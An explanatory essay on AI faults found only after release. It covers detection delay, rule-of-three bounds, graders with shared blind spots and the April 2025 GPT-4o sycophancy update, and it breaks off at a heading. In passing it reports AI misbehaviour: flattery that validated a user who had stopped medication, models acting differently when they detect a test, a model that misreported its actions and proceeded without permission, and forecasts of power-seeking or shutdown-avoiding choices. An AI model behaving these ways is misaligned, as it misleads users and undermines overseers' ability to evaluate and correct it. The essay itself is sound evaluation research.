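# AI errors found only after release, and what they show about the evaluation before it

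## What an error found after release says about earlier tests

An escaped error is a fault that was already in a product at release, but that every earlier check missed and somebody later found in use. Software engineers have long studied such faults, and the idea now also matters for artificial intelligence, especially language models. These are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn to write replies from large amounts of text. Release is when a developer puts a system into real use, and pre-release evaluation is everything the developer does to check it before then: test sets, expert testing, safety tests and small trials with users.

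An error found after release is evidence about the tests as well as the product. It is weak evidence until someone works out how the error got through, because a test may have been missing, or a test may have caught the error and a manager ignored the result. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a survey of the field with contributions from more than 100 experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

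### The checks before release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four checks that the company ran at the time on each ChatGPT update.

Developers start with offline evaluation, in which they run the model on a fixed set of prompts, without live users, and score the answers. OpenAI's sets covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Because the prompts stay the same, developers can cleanly compare the scores of one version with those of the next. The scores don't measure behaviour for which nobody wrote a prompt and a scoring rule, and OpenAI treats them only as a proxy for how useful the model is to people.

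Experts on the staff then talk with the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". They know how the model is supposed to behave, so they can notice an odd tone or a strange habit that no one thought to write a test for. But there are few of them, they have time for relatively few conversations, and they come away with only an impression, which is hard to weigh against good test scores.

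In spring 2025, the safety tests that could block a release at OpenAI checked for serious harm, mostly from malicious users. The company also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. It measured hallucination (confident false statements) and deception too, but mainly to track progress over time, so a test could reveal a fault without blocking the launch. For its most capable models, OpenAI also tested whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and used red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack a model to find its weak points.

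The last of the four tests is the A/B test. The company gives the new version to a small random group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's: thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. This is the only one of the four in which ordinary people bring their own questions. It measures what they like and do, so if an answer pleases a user but harms them later, the test records that they liked it but not the harm.

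### The dates of a fault

Suppose a company sells veterinary clinics an assistant that drafts dosage cards. (The example is invented.) One of its faults has the following history.

| Date | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Introduced | Retraining leaves the model prone to read a cat's weight in pounds as kilograms |
| 16 March | Released | The new version passes all four checks and goes out to clinics |
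| 20 March | First harm | A cat gets more than twice the right dose and sleeps for a day |
| 9 April | First complaint | Another cat's owner complains, and the clinic puts it down to the animal's age |
| 4 May | Recognised | A nurse compares two cards and spots the misread unit |
| 7 May | Cause found | Engineers trace the error to the retraining |
| 8 May | Fixed | The company puts the previous version back, which is called a rollback |

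The detection delay is the time from release until somebody recognises the fault, here 49 days. The owner's complaint on 9 April did not end the delay, because nobody at the clinic understood it. Diagnosis and repair took four days. Evaluation could have stopped the fault only in the two weeks before release. People record only the later dates as they happen, and have to work out the earlier ones from logs, if they kept any.

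Figures on detection delay are scarce. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that combines several language models with about 40 scheduled jobs. The faults went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and finding them took roughly 10 to 100 times as long as repairing them. The system had 4,286 unit tests (automatic checks on small pieces of code) and 827 further checks on its rules and settings, and nearly all of these passed while the faults were occurring. A person reading the output noticed about 70% of the faults. This is one small system, its owner did the study, and an AI model drafted the paper. Wu also included only incidents that went unnoticed at first and that somebody eventually noticed, so the range shows how long a fault can go unnoticed but is little guide to the typical delay. The delay can be much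 longer, as in 2026, when an AI-assisted search of the Firefox browser found flaws that were 15 and 20 years old, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

The clinic's complaints are a lagging indicator, a measure that changes only after a failure has happened. A leading indicator can warn beforehand. An offline test that included a few cats weighed in pounds would have been a leading indicator, and the company will presumably write one after 4 May. Wu tried to measure how much such later additions help, using 15 of the incidents. The checks already in place would have given partial warning of two incidents and full warning of none. The checks that operators added afterwards would wholly or largely prevent 13 from happening again. In 12 of the 15 cases, the cause lay in an area that no existing check had covered. This evidence is thin,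 but it suggests that tests based on escaped errors are good at preventing the same errors from recurring and poor at catching new ones.

### How a fault gets through

The misread weight could have reached the clinics by several routes, each calling for a different remedy.

Perhaps nobody measured the behaviour. The test set had questions about symptoms and diets but none about doses. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well as their more reliable counterparts on standard benchmarks, which were measuring something else. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, calls a gap "incidental" when the fault is detectable in principle but nobody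 has set up the measurement. The remedy is to set it up, which is easy once someone has thought of it.

Or the company did test doses, but only for animals weighed in kilograms. Here the measurement exists, but the test cases do not represent real use. One of Wu's incidents was of this kind. A component searched three places for a file that the live system kept in a fourth, then ran without its filter for five days. Its tests passed throughout because whoever wrote them had laid out the test files on the same wrong assumption. Engineers at Google write on the Google Testing Blog that one use of data from after release is to help show whether the test environment resembled what customers do. Language models add another difficulty, evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that models now distinguish tests from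 real use more often than before. Even a prompt copied faithfully from real use may therefore be unrepresentative, if the model behaves differently once it detects the test.

A third possibility is that the test set included cats weighed in pounds, but the graders were not vets and passed a tidy card with a plausible number. More prompts of the same kind would not help, since the graders would pass those cards too.

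Sometimes testers notice a problem before release and someone overrules them. A tester reports that the doses for cats look high, and the manager ships the product anyway because the trial clinics love it. OpenAI did something similar in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The fault turned out to be sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. In such cases the failure lies in the rule for deciding what to do when an expert's unease conflicts with a good score, so a developer who treats it as a gap in testing will fix the wrong thing.

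Finally, the product or its surroundings may change after the tests. When the clinics' record system switches its weight field from kilograms to pounds, an assistant that had been giving correct answers starts giving wrong ones. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool for saving Java programs' data that silently skipped any code containing a "lambda expression". Java acquired lambda expressions only in version 8, after the tool's developers had finished their work, so none of their tests could have included one. It can be hard to say whether cases like this count as escaped errors. The label fits if the weakness was in the product all along and the change only exposed it. If an update after release created the fault, the original evaluation is not at fault, although whoever approved the update may be.

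An error found after release doesn't necessarily mean that the testing was careless. Gazzola and colleagues examined 119 bug reports that users had filed on five ordinary programs, including the office suite OpenOffice. They attributed 30% to weak testing and judged the other 70% inherently hard to find before release, mostly because the fault needed one particular combination of circumstances out of an enormous number. The researchers decided by hand what a competent tester could have foreseen, and a stricter judge might have attributed many more of the bugs to weak testing. There is also little reason to expect the same split for language models, which accept any text as input.

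Some harm after release involves no evaluation failure. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability on the company's own scale. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company said that it had strengthened its protections accordingly. If someone later uses the model for an attack, that will not mean the tests missed the capability, because OpenAI measured it, published it and accepted the risk. Critics can argue with that decision. However, a hole in the protections that nobody had found before release would be a true escape.

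### When reading the answer is no longer enough

Much human oversight of AI consists of people reading a system's output and judging whether it is right, which works as long as they can tell. Gazzola and colleagues sorted their 83 hard-to-find failures by how visible they were. In 14 the program reported the problem, and in 25 it crashed. The remaining 44, or 53%, were silent, meaning the program carried on and gave no sign that a user could recognise without already knowing the correct result. Their example is a flight simulator that gets the flight conditions slightly wrong. Software testers call this difficulty the oracle problem, because they need an independent source of correct answers to check results against.

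Errors by language models are harder to notice because they are well written. In one of Wu's incidents, a bug filled a store of research notes with error messages. The model summarising the notes wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system sent this to the user as a routine briefing, and no check raised an alarm. A fabricated citation, which refers to a case, paper or quotation that does not exist, also looks convincing, but the reader can at least look it up.

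As the work gets harder, people lose the ability to check an AI system's output before using it. A veterinary nurse who knows cats can check a dosage card at a glance, but not a new treatment plan that an AI system has assembled from thousands of case records, and perhaps nobody else at the clinic can either. Unless there is some other test, such as running a program or redoing a calculation, the clinic has only lagging indicators, and the first evidence that the plan was wrong may be a sick animal.

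Developers also commonly use people's ratings in training, as a reward signal that makes highly rated answers more likely in future. If the raters cannot see an error, training may reinforce it.

Wu's 70% is a good argument for reading the output of systems one understands. The human reader who outperformed thousands of automatic checks had built the system, read its messages every day and knew what a normal one looked like. I would not extend the argument to systems whose work the reader can't understand.

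### Why a count of escapes is ambiguous

The number of errors reported after release is not enough to judge a developer's testing, because it also depends on how much people use the model and on the reporting probability, the chance that one occurrence of a fault is both noticed and reported. Suppose an assistant makes one error in every 100,000 answers, gives a million answers a month, and has a reporting probability of one in ten. The company then receives an average of one report a month. If the average rises to two, the model may be making errors twice as often, or people may be using it twice as much or reporting one error in five.

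AI use has grown. By late 2025, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

Looking harder can have an even larger effect, as it did with Firefox. Mozilla, which makes the browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025, 60 to 70 in February and again in March 2026, and 423 in April. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had identified 271 of the bugs fixed in April, all for a single release. The total rose because engineers were clearing out old faults with a better search tool, but someone who saw only the monthly totals could wrongly conclude that Firefox had become more than ten times worse.

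In medicine, the same problem is called surveillance bias. *Slow data public health* points out that trends in diagnoses can differ from trends in disease. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of research on infections after bowel surgery, cites a study in which recorded infection rates rose with the quality of the audit.

A low count of errors found after release is not reassuring by itself. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the infrastructure that runs language models, separates loud failures, which set off alarms, from silent ones, in which the system reports success and passes every health check but the answer is wrong. Few silent failures are recorded because most operators have nothing in place to detect them.

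A count of errors found after release also leaves out the faults that testing catches, so it doesn't reflect the releases a company stops. In late September 2026, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, CBS News reported. The model had been due in October. Pearl (2026) writes in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and would push ahead with a task without asking the user's permission.

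The Google Testing Blog recommends comparing the number of faults found before release with the number found after. Outsiders can seldom do this for AI because developers keep much of what they learn in internal testing private. The ratio also changes when users become more watchful. Dividing reports by the amount of use removes one source of confusion, and dating each fault from its introduction partly removes another. The probability that an error is reported is harder to estimate, because errors that nobody notices are never reported.

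## What a finite test can rule out, and when use reveals the rest

A developer who tests a model on 3,000 conversations and finds no failures has evidence that failures are rare, but the model could still fail in about one conversation in a thousand. Statisticians call the calculation behind that figure the rule of three.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the model fails in one conversation. If the conversations are independent of one another, the chance that it gets through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The developer wants the largest p at which a clean test would still have been reasonably likely. By convention the cut-off is 5%, so

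(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/n.

For 3,000 test conversations without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. At that rate, a chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day would fail 100,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million conversations without a failure, and the chatbot could still fail 100 times a day.

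One failure in the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the developer then retrains the model to remove the fault, the count of test conversations should strictly go back to zero, because the earlier ones were with a different model. Mills (1993), in *Zero-Defect Software*, made this a rule for ordinary programs, with testers restarting certification after any fix and ignoring their previous results.

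The "95%" means that if the true rate were 0.1% or more, at most 5% of such tests would come out clean. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.1%. A claim like that requires stating what one believed before the test. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) does this for an observer who starts with no idea how reliable a program is. After t hours without a failure, that observer should give even odds that the first failure will come within the next t hours. By the same reasoning, after 3,000 clean conversations with the chatbot, the observer should give even odds of a failure in the next 3,000, which a service of that size gets through in 2.6 seconds.

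Someone with good reason to expect a reliable model can be more optimistic, but that optimism comes mostly from the reason rather than the test. In one example, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand more or less has to believe in the million hours before testing starts.

### How long users take to find a fault

After release, the number of trials is enormous but hardly anyone is grading them. A simple model of discovery is

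reports per day = uses per day × failure rate × reporting probability

Suppose people use a system 100 million times a day, it fails once in every 10 million uses, and users notice and report one failure in 1,000. The system fails 10 times a day and generates 0.01 reports a day, so the first report takes 100 days on average, by which time the system has failed about 1,000 times. A test of 3,000 conversations before release would have had a 0.03% chance of including a failure.

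The wait varies widely around its average. The first report has an even chance of arriving within 69 days and a 5% chance of taking more than 300. If the company dismisses the first two reports as oddities and acts on the third, the average wait before it acts is 300 days. The model also treats users' reports as independent, which they no longer are once somebody posts a screenshot and thousands of people go looking for the same fault.

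Some kinds of fault are more likely to be reported than others. The three hypothetical faults below each affect an assistant with 100 million uses a day.

| Fault | Failure rate | Failures a day | Share reported | Reports a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reply turns into gibberish | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 0.01 |
| The reply gives a shop's old opening hours | 1 in 10 million | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
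| The reply slightly misstates a drug's side effects | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |

The company receives a report of each fault in the table about once every 100 days, although the third occurs 10,000 times as often as the first. A lack of reports is ambiguous in the same way. By the rule of three, 300 days without a report put an upper bound of 0.01 on the average number of reports a day. This limits only the product of the failure rate and the reporting probability, so it doesn't rule out any of the three faults. To estimate the two separately, the company needs another source of information, such as experts who check a random sample of real conversations whether or not anyone has complained.

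### Most faults are rare ones

The discussion so far has assumed a system with a single fault, but real programs have many, with very different failure rates. The classic evidence comes from IBM, where Ed Adams examined every failure report for nine of the company's most widely used products over several years and traced each to its origin. He published the analysis in 1984. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reproduces the data, averaged here over the nine products.

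| Average time between appearances, in years of use | Share of all faults | Share of the failures a typical user sees |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column follows from the other two, because a group's share of the failures is proportional to its share of the faults divided by the time between appearances. The two groups that appear least often make up 61.6% of the faults and cause 2.9% of the failures, while the two that appear most often make up 1.4% and cause 53.7%. The pattern was nearly the same in all nine products, which included operating systems, compilers and databases.

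A fault that appears about once in 5,000 years of use will probably never affect a given customer, but among 5,000 customers it will appear about once a year.

Littlewood and Strigini use the same finding to explain why testing yields less and less. Faults with high failure rates tend to show up early, so engineers remove them first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing them improves the program less. The discovery model predicts the same pattern after release. With 100 million uses a day and one failure in 1,000 reported, a fault with a rate of one in 100,000 is first reported after a day on average. The average wait is 100 days for a rate of one in 10 million, and 27 years for one in a billion.

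It isn't clear that engineers should try to find and fix the rarest faults. Mills, citing Adams, puts the chance that a fix introduces a new fault at 15% or more, and the new fault may be worse than one that appears once in 5,000 years. Cobb and Mills wanted testers to draw their cases at random from expected use, to find the frequent faults first. They calculated from Adams's data that such testing lengthens the time between failures 21 times as effectively as tests designed to exercise every part of the code, and Mills later put the figure at about 30. Both papers promote a development method built around this kind of testing. The calculation also treats all failures as equally bad. Mills partly allows for that by letting testers identify critical cases and always include them, however rare they are in use.

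Adams's percentages describe IBM's products of that period. Nobody can count a language model's faults in the same way, because they are not separate mistakes in lines of code. But the same mechanism should apply to any system whose failures vary widely in frequency. Testing removes the common failures first, so the ones that remain are disproportionately rare.

The number of faults found before release is also a poor guide to how many remain. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) describes a study of two releases of a large commercial system with many hundreds of modules. In both releases, almost all the faults that testers found were in modules that then had almost no faults in operation. The testers may have worked harder on those modules and removed most of their faults, but the study had no data on testing effort to check this.

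### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Some equipment in civil aircraft must have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to show similar reliability by testing. Its example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but a single failure would still be too little data for a good estimate.

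Extrapolating from the trend as engineers remove bugs does not necessarily avoid impractically long tests. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the logarithms of one program's failure probability per input, which had fallen from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six stages of repair. By extending the line, they estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

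The developer's record may make up only part of the difference. Littlewood and Strigini considered a method that has succeeded n times out of n. An observer with no other information should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company whose last eight releases all met its standard, that is 90%. The calculation assumes that the ninth release is drawn from the same population as the first eight, which is generous when each model is meant to do things its predecessors could not.

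Testing can still be useful for chatbots despite these results. A company may be content with one failure in a million, and it can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accepted that faster and cheaper computers had made far more extensive testing feasible. They also complained that readers had wrongly credited them with setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can practically collect. They wrote that with more computing power, other doubts become more important, including whether the oracle that supplies the correct answers is trustworthy.

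A computer can easily generate 3 million conversations with a language model, but a person who spends a minute judging each one would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

The rule of three uses only whether each prompt got a good or bad answer. But a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt may draw 9,999 refusals and one set of dangerous instructions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimates the chance of a bad answer for each prompt and calls it the elicitation probability. Two prompts may both pass a test, but if one has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 and the other of one in a trillion, the first is much more worrying.

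The method then looks only at the worst prompts. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the top end follows a nearly straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst prompt among n future ones, they set S to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert ψ back to a probability.

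An invented example shows how a test that produced no bad answers can still be used to forecast them. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−4. On the straight line, every tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, here a third. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have an elicitation probability of about 10^−2.7, or one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60.

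In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the actual results in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the more worrying errors because they give a developer false confidence.

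They also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer across all uses, which can be high even when no single prompt is likely to produce one. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. When made from 1,000 prompts, these forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Most of this work measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that in a single pass. But real harm can be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per prompt and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. Another experiment used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model, given different instructions about its role, would choose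 to gain power or avoid being shut down. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, though a model's choice between two options may not match what it does when it can act freely.

The largest gap the researchers tested between sample and use was a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 prompts to 100 million conversations is a factor of 100,000, and the straight line has to hold over that whole range. The line is also fitted to only ten points, and a different sample of prompts can change its slope. The researchers drew test and later prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails. Above all, somebody must define the behaviour before anyone can estimate its probability. The method could have helped with the veterinary assistant's misread weights only if the company had already thought of checking doses.

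### When the test conversations are not a fair sample

The rule of three makes assumptions that tests of language models seldom meet, including that the trials are independent. Suppose the developer produced those 3,000 conversations by writing 100 scenarios and rewording each one 30 times. If the model handles all 30 versions of a scenario in the same way, the test contains only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. The model will probably handle some versions differently, so the correct bound lies between the two.

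Another assumption is that test prompts resemble what users ask. Suppose 2% of real conversations are of a kind missing from the test, such as questions that give a cat's weight in pounds. The clean test puts a bound of 0.1% on the failure rate in the other 98% of conversations, but no bound on the rate in the missing 2%. In the worst case, the model fails in all of the missing conversations, so the overall bound is about 2.1%. More tests of the familiar kind cannot lower it below 2%. Deployment simulation, which replays the openings of real past conversations to an unreleased model, is one attempt to fill such gaps.

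### Graders who miss errors

The rule also assumes that the grader recognises every failure. If it catches only a share s of them, the rate of visible failures is s × p, and the same derivation gives a bound of 3/(s × n) on p.

If a grader misses half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n, where n is the number of conversations tested with no detected failures. After 3,000 such conversations, the failure rate could be as high as 0.2%, which is 200,000 failures a day at 100 million conversations a day. To claim a failure rate of at most one in a million, the developer would need 6 million conversations with no detected failures. If the grader catches only one failure in ten, the bound after 3,000 conversations is 1%.

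The developer has to know s to use the formula. One way to estimate it is to plant known errors among the answers and count how many the grader flags. Even if the grader catches all 20 planted errors, the 95% lower bound on s is only 86%. The planted errors are also likely to be easier to catch than the ones that matter, because somebody has already recognised them.

The figure of 6/n is too low in many cases because it assumes the grader has the same 50% chance of catching any given failure. If the grader catches every arithmetic failure but no failures of medical judgement, and the two are equally common, it still catches 50% on average. The bound on arithmetic failures is then 3/n, but there is no bound on medical ones, however many conversations the grader reads.

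### Why a second check may add little

Adding graders helps less when they miss the same failures. If two graders each miss half of all failures, and their misses are independent, together they miss only a quarter, and five graders miss about 3%. Now suppose that no grader can detect 40% of failures, perhaps because none of them knows the subject, and that each catches five-sixths of the rest. Each grader alone still catches half of all failures, but together they miss at least 40%, however many there are.

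| Number of graders | Caught, if misses are independent | Bound after 3,000 clean conversations | Caught, if 40% are invisible to all | Bound after 3,000 clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.20% | 50% | 0.20% |
| 2 | 75% | 0.13% | 58% | 0.17% |
| 5 | 97% | 0.10% | 60% | 0.17% |

With a shared blind spot, nearly all the benefit of adding graders comes from the second one, and no number of further graders will catch more than 60% of failures. Even five clean verdicts provide no evidence that the failures invisible to all the graders are absent.

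Software engineers met this problem when they tried to build reliable systems by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. If three versions fail independently, each on one input in a million, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe a test of this assumption of independence by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, and they failed together far more often than independence would predict.

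Littlewood and Strigini explain why this can happen even when the teams never share a mistake. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard and the next version is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose each version fails on one input in 1,000. If all inputs are equally hard, two versions fail together once in a million. If all the failures fall on the hardest 1% of inputs, where each version fails a tenth of the time, they fail together once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. In experiments, the voting systems did beat single versions, but by much less than they would have if failures were independent.

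A developer also can't easily test whether two checks are independent. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version of a program fails once in 10,000 hours, and the versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate of three in 100 million per hour, but the true rate is more than 300 times higher.

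The same arithmetic applies to people and programs that grade a model's answers. Two language models trained on similar text may well have trouble judging the same answers, and so may two doctors with the same training. The veterinary clinic would gain more from a short program, even a crude one, that recalculates each dose from the animal's measured weight, since there is no reason to expect its errors to fall on the same cards as a human reader's.

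## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The A/B test that supported the launch measured much the same thing that the training had rewarded, so it added little as a second check.

OpenAI published a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, at the end of April and a longer account on 2 May. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called the short post "relatively thin" but was much happier with the longer one, comparing it to a good report on a service outage.

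### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The company expected users to find the change fairly subtle and so did little to announce it beyond a post on X in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the model's improved intelligence and personality.

OpenAI staff spent the weekend watching early usage and feedback, while users posted many examples of the chatbot's overeager tone on social media, Fortune (2025) reported. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before every conversation. A system prompt is quick to change but affects replies less than further training does. On Monday 28 April engineers started a full rollback, which they spread over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Altman wrote on Tuesday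 that all free users had the older version again and that paying users would hopefully get it later that day, according to Fortune.

VentureBeat reported that when one user proposed selling "shit on a stick" as a joke present, ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. In a more worrying case, described in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

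People were also baiting the chatbot for fun by then, so the screenshots show what it would say, but not how often it said such things in ordinary conversations. OpenAI has not published the rate of such responses for the withdrawn version.

The detection delay was short, about three days. Around 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the flattery was easy to spot and funny enough to share. In the discovery model, use, failure rate and reporting probability were all high.

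But the version that OpenAI put back was sycophantic too. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that staff called the April update HH and the restored version, released in late March, GG. After the HH release, Altman admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. It had been in use for about a month by then. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

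In March, Altman and other leaders had already received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The emails were a reason to check for this kind of behaviour before the next release, although they are not evidence about HH, which did not exist yet.

### How the training came to favour flattery

To produce an update, OpenAI's engineers start with a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on ideal replies written by people or by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the scores that several reward signals give its replies. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. The engineers also weight each signal, and the model's behaviour depends on both the signals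 and their weights.

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable of two answers. The update also changed, among other things, the model's use of memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

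The company has not published how it weighted the signals, but an invented example shows how the effect could arise. A user asks about a bad business idea, and the model can give a candid reply or a flattering one. The main signal scores the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. Engineers are considering two new signals, each scoring the candid reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weights in training | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
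|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Main signal 80%, one new signal 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Main signal 60%, both new signals 20% each | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Adding either new signal alone to the main one doesn't change which reply wins, but adding both makes training favour flattery. OpenAI tests many small changes separately before combining them into one model, and it reported that each of the April changes had looked beneficial by itself. Engineers can't find a fault that arises only from the combination until they test the combined model.

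OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Nobody has published an experiment that retrains the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and compares the results, so the size of the thumbs signal's contribution is unknown. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries were more definite, and blamed the heavy weight training gave to exchanges users liked.

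User approval had also been shaping GPT-4o before April. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, traces the model's sycophancy partly to training on user feedback. ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model on the users' choices, a method known inside the company as "local user preference optimization". According to the article, prerelease versions that relied heavily on this data did not get much better at science or reasoning in internal tests, but users loved the model, and engineers kept using the method even though some staff had warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe. If this is right, the thumbs signal added to an existing pressure, which would also help explain why GG was sycophantic.

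### What each check showed

The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those for behaviour, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. The omission is odd because the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly ruled out flattering users or always agreeing with them. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. They were also researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model copies the user's manner or opinions, but none of this work had become part of the release process.

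Testing for sycophancy was feasible at the time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. The gap in OpenAI's testing was what Bajaj calls incidental, because the company could have closed it.

The safety tests did little to catch the sycophancy because they mostly concerned malicious users. A person who asks for an opinion on a business plan isn't trying to misuse the model, and an overenthusiastic answer contains no forbidden material.

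Engineers made many candidate versions of the update, kept a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The remaining warning was the expert testers' unease, and accounts differ on how specific it was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH off, and they report that it objected to the model's over-the-top validation and eagerness to prolong the conversation. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.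 Both accounts could be accurate if the team used the word in its discussions but not in its formal test reports. However, OpenAI had a reason to play down the warning, and former or unhappy employees may have had a reason to exaggerate it.

### Why the A/B test was not an independent check

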